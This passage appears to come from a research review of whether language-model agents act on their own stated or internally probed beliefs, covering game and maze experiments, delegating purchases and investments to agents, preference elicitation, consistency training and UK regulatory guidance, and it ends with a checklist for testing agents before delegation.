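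The size of the loss is better evidence. Llama's play closed only 34.4% of the gap between the earnings from random play and those from the best possible play. If random play earned 5 points a round and the best play earned 7, Llama would earn about 5.7. Acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, raising Llama's earnings in this example to about 6.95. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on the beliefs they stated in words, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the probe.

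The prompt told the models that players might adapt, so a model that expected its opponent to change could reasonably choose something other than the best response to past behavior. But this can't explain Llama's strong preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was, even if the probe's estimate clearly favored B. Listing B before A didn't remove the preference.

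To test whether the internal estimate influences the choice, the researchers added the pattern found by the probe to the model's activity, as if the model had seen a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices toward those it would make against that opponent in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, the figure for gpt-oss was close to chance. The model's choice may depend on other activity that the probe doesn't capture.

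### Why giving a model its own belief didn't reliably help

The researchers also wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a lot and reduced their preference for A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs in any of the three kinds of game.

After estimating a probability, the model still has to multiply it by the payoffs and compare the results, but these models had to answer with only an action. In poker, the model would also have to predict how the other players would respond to a bet. A better estimate of an opponent's card can't make up for skipping these steps. Sun and colleagues found the same limit in GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

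This matters for designs that keep the beliefs outside the language model. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program applies Bayes' rule and gives the model a probability for each possible state, so the model only has to choose an action. This is meant to stop the model from acting differently after two histories that are worded differently but imply the same probabilities. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether showing an agent hand-built beliefs improves its decisions. The results from the games suggest that any improvement will depend on whether the agent can also work out what each action is worth.

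Newer models did better when Sobotka and colleagues repeated the tests that don't require access to internal activity with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When GPT-5.4 mini ran without reasoning, acting on its stated belief would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. The two reasoning models showed little preference for particular letters. The researchers report the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it's unclear how much reasoning would help in larger games.

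In long games, models also make errors in updating their beliefs, before they choose an action. In one version, one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Seeing A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, which raises an even chance to 69%. Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount early on but too little in later rounds. Updates by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 worsened more slowly. Some of the decline may come from the measure, which uses the logarithm of the odds. When a probability is near 99%, an error of half a percentage point can double the odds.

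### A maze with nothing hidden

The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues shows whether a similar gap appears without an opponent or hidden information. Before every move, gpt-oss-20b sees the whole maze and whether it has the key, so it shouldn't need to remember or infer anything. It still has to plan, because the locked door blocks the way to the goal.

The researchers used probes to estimate where the model "believed" it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. For each possible move, they averaged the value of the resulting position over the probes' estimates. The belief-action gap is the highest average minus the average for the move the model made. Reasoning reduced this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, although the probes' estimates of position became less precise.

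These figures are weak evidence because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Random guessing among four directions would predict 25%. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both.

The model's answers to direct questions are more informative. The researchers repeatedly interrupted its reasoning to see which move it favored and to ask six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Its favored move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of the six answers becoming correct or incorrect. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The model could still have misjudged the route, since it could know that a cell was free without knowing whether that cell led to the key. This is a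 less likely explanation for the three moves into walls.

The pattern therefore extends beyond games to at least one reasoning model, though that model is small and old and was tested in a single maze. Its written reasoning strongly influenced its moves. Adding a sentence that called its second choice correct usually made it switch, even when it had assigned a probability of at least 95% to the move it would otherwise have made. Adding a neutral sentence rarely had this effect.

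### When the model is playing someone else

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B role-play people in a trust game. The player has $10 and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. The models first predicted how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent, then played 50 characters with different traits.

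The researchers correlated the predicted order of the groups with the actual order, where 1 means the two orders match. Showing a model its own predictions before it played raised the typical correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1 for the smaller one, but lowered Gemma's from 0.40 to about zero. When the researchers supplied slightly altered predictions instead, no model followed them well. These correlations are rough, since a trait with two groups, such as citizenship, can only score 1 or −1. In a separate test over six rounds, most forecasts of a character's next moves were less accurate for rounds further ahead.

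A mismatch here means something different from one in STOCKTAKE, because the model predicts how a kind of person behaves, not which action will earn the most. A character who sends $2 when the model predicted $5 hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since real people often don't act as they say they will. The mismatch does harm researchers who use the simulated choices as evidence about human behavior. An agent that orders stock for a user, however, has a goal, and if it correctly predicts a shortage but orders too little, the user pays $20 for every missed sale.

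## Delegating economic decisions to an AI agent

A user who lets an agent buy or invest can lose money because the agent's probabilities are wrong, because its choices don't follow from them, or because it weighs gains and losses differently from the user. Any of these errors can lead to the same bad purchase, but each needs a different remedy.

### One order of Christmas stock

Suppose a shop owner with $10,000 in savings asks an agent whether to spend $5,000 on Christmas stock. The stock will either sell for $10,000, a gain of $5,000, or end up worthless. The true chance that it sells is 55%, so buying it gains $500 on average.

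The owner should still decline if losing half her savings would hurt her much more than gaining $5,000 would help. With logarithmic utility, she should buy only if the chance p that the stock sells satisfies

p × ln 1.5 + (1 − p) × ln 0.5 > 0

which means a chance above 63%. At 55%, placing the order is as bad for her as losing about $850 for certain. Any one of the three errors is enough to make the agent place it anyway:

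| What goes wrong | Chance of selling that the agent states | Chance that it should require, by its own standards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 63% | Declines |
| The probability is too high | 75% | 63% | Buys |
| The choice doesn't follow from the probability | 55% | 63% | Buys |
| The agent cares only about average profit | 55% | 50% | Buys |

An agent that states inflated probabilities needs better evidence or a correction based on its record. If stock has sold only 55% of the time when the agent said 75%, a program can replace the 75% with 55%. Better reasoning about payoffs wouldn't fix the probability, just as it wouldn't have helped the overconfident coding contractors.

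If the choice doesn't follow from the probability, the owner can have the agent reason before it chooses, or let a program make the choice. If the wording of the odds causes the mismatch, the program can rewrite them in a standard form. A general instruction to act like a rational investor is a weak remedy, since it barely improved the answers of the models Bini and colleagues tested.

An agent that considers only average profit needs information about how a loss would affect the owner. Otherwise it will apply whatever attitude to risk the model has. Stating the costs in the prompt is a good start, although the models in the diagnosis experiment often adjusted their choices too little or too much.

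Correcting one error can make an agent's decisions worse if that error was offsetting another. Suppose an overconfident agent states a probability of 75% but is also too cautious and won't buy below 80%. It declines, which is right for the owner, because the two errors cancel. If she corrects only the caution, so that the agent requires 63%, it will wrongly buy. She should therefore check for all three errors before correcting any of them.

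### Should the agent make the final choice?

An agent that decides alone can use all the information it finds, including details it wouldn't have factored into a probability. It can also handle decisions that a simple threshold can't, such as how much to order each week when ships may be late. But if it never states a probability, the owner has no record showing which error caused a loss.

Asking the agent to state its probabilities and payoffs before it decides creates that record. It also tends to make the choice more consistent, as seeing a probability did in the diagnosis experiment. But as that experiment also showed, an agent that has just written "55%" may be less willing to tell the owner that it doesn't know.

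The agent can instead supply only the estimates, while a program applies a fixed rule, such as buying when the chance is above 63%. The choice then always follows from the stated probability, and the threshold expresses the owner's attitude to risk as a number she can see and change. Applying such a threshold raised every model's score on the hardest exam in the quiz experiment. However, the rule doesn't correct errors in the probability, so a wrong estimate can still lead to a wrong decision.

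It also discards whatever the agent noticed but left out of the probability. Suppose an agent reviews 100 secondhand laptops for resale. A good laptop earns $30 and a bad one loses $50, so a buyer who cares about average profit should require a chance above 50/80, or 62.5%. The agent states 60% for every laptop, and 60 of them are in fact good. The rule buys none and earns nothing. Left to itself, the agent would have bought 40, of which 32 are good:

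32 × $30 − 8 × $50 = $560

The rule has cost the buyer $560, even though the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The rule was still better than picking the 40 laptops at random, which would have yielded about 24 good ones and lost $80.

Andrews takes the failures Yamin and colleagues found as a sign that stated probabilities aren't a fully coherent basis for models' decisions. The loss is probably small for the strongest models, which largely passed Smolin and Wilder's similar test. A buyer with enough past outcomes can also recover much of the missing information by treating the agent's recommendation as evidence. In the laptop example, the chance is 80% when the agent recommends buying and about 47% when it doesn't, so a rule that uses both figures would buy the same 40 laptops.

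A fixed rule seems best for small, repeated purchases with known payoffs, once someone has checked the probabilities. When the agent has to plan ahead or come up with the options itself, having it state its estimates and then decide makes more sense.

### Can people tell an agent what they want?

A fixed rule and an agent both need the user's preferences. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices as ways to convey them. They had 267 people in the US choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them from 13 new pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the instructions, and another received only the 13 earlier choices. The participants also chose from the new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare their choices with the agents'. The agents'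 choices could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

| What the agent had to go on | New choices that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Past choices worked slightly better than instructions, but each added less than 10 points to what Claude achieved with no information about the person. Two past choices did as well as the written instructions if they came from the less obvious questions. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546, so people seem to have had useful information about their preferences that they didn't write down.

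Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard expected-utility formula to each person's 13 choices. The formula matched 75% of the new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%. This is good evidence for using a fixed rule when the odds are known and the options are this simple. The match rates don't show how much money a mismatch would cost, because many of the harder questions offered lotteries with similar expected values.

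It's also debatable whether an agent should copy every choice. Some people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both pairs. Past choices had their largest advantage over written instructions for people who often reversed their preferences this way. Someone who regards such a reversal as a mistake may not want an agent to repeat it.

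People were also bad at judging which agent understood them better. Leaving out ties, 56% delegated to the agent that matched them more often, which could easily be chance. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but the two models differed when a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A user who supplies both should therefore say which takes priority.

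### Expecting the agent to share one's tastes

Some users may not give instructions at all because they expect the agent to choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people in the US make economic choices and predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. Two of the tasks were gambles:

| Gamble | People's average wager | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average wager |
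|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of receiving three times the wager | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Up to 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of receiving 2.5 times the wager | 92 | 97 | 123 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than people in the first gamble and bolder in the second, so a user couldn't have corrected for the difference by assuming it was always too cautious. People's predictions of GPT-4o's choices also tended to follow their own choices. Someone who wagered 10 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would wager about 4 tokens more. Experience with AI tools didn't clearly reduce this tendency.

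The experiment took place in January 2025, and GPT-4o answered without reasoning, so its wagers are weak evidence of how current models would bet. People's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI is more likely to last. In a follow-up, they projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how this would affect delegation. In the model, the loss from delegating grows with the square of the distance between the agent's choice and the user's ideal. A user who imagines that the agent will move 40% of the way toward that ideal perceives only 60% of the true distance, and so expects only 0.6² = 36% of the true loss. Such users delegate too often. This result is theoretical, since nobody in the experiment delegated anything.

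Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how people respond to AI recommendations when they make the final decision themselves. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. Some saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and others a conservative one from GPT-4o, although both models received the same information about the products.

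About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations reached people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 40 percentage points more into risky products, the people who saw it would end up with about 15 points more in those products. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference either. With an agent that had authority to invest, the whole difference would have reached the portfolios, because no person would have adjusted the recommendations first.

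Few studies observe people delegating decisions that matter to AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most measure intentions or self-reported use instead. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents negotiate with each other, where consumers who delegate to weaker models can get systematically worse deals.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on investment advice in which human advisers endorsed fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time before they faced any pressure from the investor, while none of seven language models ever did. Better fraud detection may therefore justify using a model that matches the user's taste for risk poorly, but the user can also have a model screen investments for fraud and still decide how much risk to take.

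### Training a model to be consistent

If a model's choices contradict each other, a developer could try to remove the contradictions through training. In August 2026, Andrews proposed generating betting or purchasing problems, collecting a model's answers, and calculating how badly they conflict. The result can serve as a test score or a training penalty. The calculation requires no labeled correct answers, because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

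For probabilities, the penalty is the largest sure profit a bettor could make per dollar of stakes. The forecaster who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain loses 20 cents on two one-dollar tickets, so the penalty is 0.1. For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, or 0.2 for the contradictory portfolios with an index of 0.8.

A model could pass both of these tests and still fail to connect its beliefs to its choices. Andrews therefore adds a condition that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one risk-averse utility function could explain all of a model's purchases. Suppose each unit of asset A pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, each unit of B pays a dollar if it doesn't, and the model spends 100 points in each round:

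| | Price of A | Price of B | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 1 | 40 A and 20 B |
| Round 2 | 1 | 1 | 45 A and 55 B |

In round 1, the model buys more of A even though A costs twice as much as B. For a risk-averse buyer, this makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as no rain, a chance of at least 67%. In round 2, the prices are equal and the model buys more of B, which makes sense only if the chance of rain is at most 50%. No single belief about the chance of rain fits both purchases. GARP, the standard test for contradictory purchases, doesn't detect this because the second portfolio would have cost 145 points in round 1, more than the model had.

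Andrews measures the size of the conflict by counting one holding as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number e. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which the conflict disappears. Here that e is 45/55, because the difference between the two holdings in round 2 then no longer counts, so the penalty is about 0.18.

These tests are appealing mainly because they are exhaustive. If a model's answers pass, at least one set of beliefs and preferences of the required kind fits all of them, so no further test of the same answers could show that they violate that standard of rationality.

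An efficiency index can equal 1 despite a contradiction when one portfolio costs exactly the budget spent on another. Andrews proves that, under mild conditions, drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents this. Andrews also proves that the penalty for the joint test is zero exactly when the purchases pass, that a computer can calculate it efficiently, and that it changes smoothly with the model's purchases as long as every holding is above zero. Smooth changes help in training because small improvements then earn small rewards. Andrews did not test or train a model, and found no published use of the joint test on language models.

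Some indirect evidence suggests that training could work. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues, who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also contradicted each other less. But a model could also get a low penalty by following a fixed rule that ignores forecasts. A model that spends half its budget on each asset at every price, even when heavy rain is forecast, has a penalty of zero on the joint test, because a chooser with logarithmic utility and a belief of 50% would do the same.

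The joint test can also reject sensible choices, such as some made by people who avoid unknown odds or who need money more in some outcomes than in others. For instance, the shop owner might value an extra dollar more if her supplier goes bankrupt. Andrews suggests weaker tests that would allow for both.

Most importantly for the shop owner, consistency training can't give the agent her goals. An agent that buys the Christmas stock solely to maximize average profit can have a penalty of zero, so the training would not push it to choose differently.

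### Fine-tuning on consistent purchases

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, trained Amazon's Chronos-2 on consistent choices to predict what people would buy, rather than to make purchases itself. Chronos-2 forecasts time series such as sales figures and isn't a language model.

The researchers created 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 purchases at varying prices. For each purchase, a program drew random portfolios that used up the budget until it found one that satisfied GARP together with the earlier purchases. They trained the model on 40,000 of these consumers, then tested it on 154 real people who had each made 50 choices among three assets. The model predicted each person's later choices from their first 35 choices and the later prices.

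Training cut the average prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. Over the next 10 choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for the other 33.

The gain may not come from consistency with GARP, however, because the artificial purchases also taught the model that people spend exactly their budget and that prices limit how much they can buy. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original. They did not compare it with a model trained on random purchases that used up the same budgets, which would show how much consistency with GARP contributed.

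Aguiar and Kashaev prefer their method to Andrews's penalty, which they think could interfere with training and requires someone to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that the efficiency index is an unreliable measure of how rational a person is. Their results don't show that either method would make an agent choose better. But an agent can be consistent without knowing what its user tends to want, and a model that predicts purchases could help it learn that.

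### Who is responsible when the agent chooses badly?

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. It makes a business responsible for the actions of an AI agent it uses, just as it is for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

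The guidance gives the example of an agent that asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The business should have someone with suitable experience review the agent's answers regularly, and should fix the agent quickly if it keeps recommending deals that don't match customers' preferences.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, set out its expectations for AI agents in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that its main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions quickly and on a large scale. Companies that offer these agents have to identify which of these activities need authorization. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that this could bring technology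 companies under financial regulation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that, for firms the FCA already regulates, obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

People who ask a general-purpose chatbot for financial advice have less protection. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, found that about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for such advice, but few know they would have no formal recourse. About one in five are open to letting AI make decisions for them.

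### What to test before delegating

The CMA tells businesses to test their agents before deployment, but its guidance doesn't explain how to test decisions under uncertainty. The experiments on probabilities and choices suggest five checks. A user or business should run them with the same model, reasoning setting and instructions that the agent will use for real decisions.

| Check | What to do | Result that counts against delegating |
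|---|---|---|
| Repeated elicitation | Ask for the probability 20 times and the decision 20 times, each in a new conversation | The agent usually states a probability well below the threshold but usually buys, or the reverse |
| Matched wordings | Describe the same outcomes and odds as gains, as losses and with an explicit threshold | Decisions differ clearly more between wordings than between repeats of one wording |
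| Swapped labels | Reverse the order of the options, then exchange their names | The agent follows the position or name when one option is clearly better for the user |
| Varied payoffs | Keep the odds and change the possible gain or loss | The decision stays the same when the threshold crosses the stated probability, or the probability changes with the payoffs |
| Irrelevant context | Add a photograph or story and say that it has no bearing on the decision | Decisions change clearly more than they do between repeats without it |

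The shop owner could vary the payoffs by offering the agent a smaller order on the same terms. Her threshold for $1,000 of stock is about 53%, so at a 55% chance she should buy it but refuse the $5,000 order. If the agent knows her savings and attitude to risk and states 55% both times, but gives the same answer to both orders, it isn't using her payoffs properly.

Ten runs of each version would be too few to detect anything but a large effect. If an agent bought 9 times out of 10 under one wording and 4 times out of 10 under another, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The test should also include cases far from the threshold, because a different decision near it usually costs the user little.

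An agent can pass all five checks with inflated probabilities, so the user also has to compare its forecasts with what happened. The user can test whether the agent understands their preferences by having it make some decisions they have already made, without showing it their choices. The user then needs to compare its score with that of the same model given no information about them, because Claude matched 65% of people's lottery choices without knowing anything about those people.
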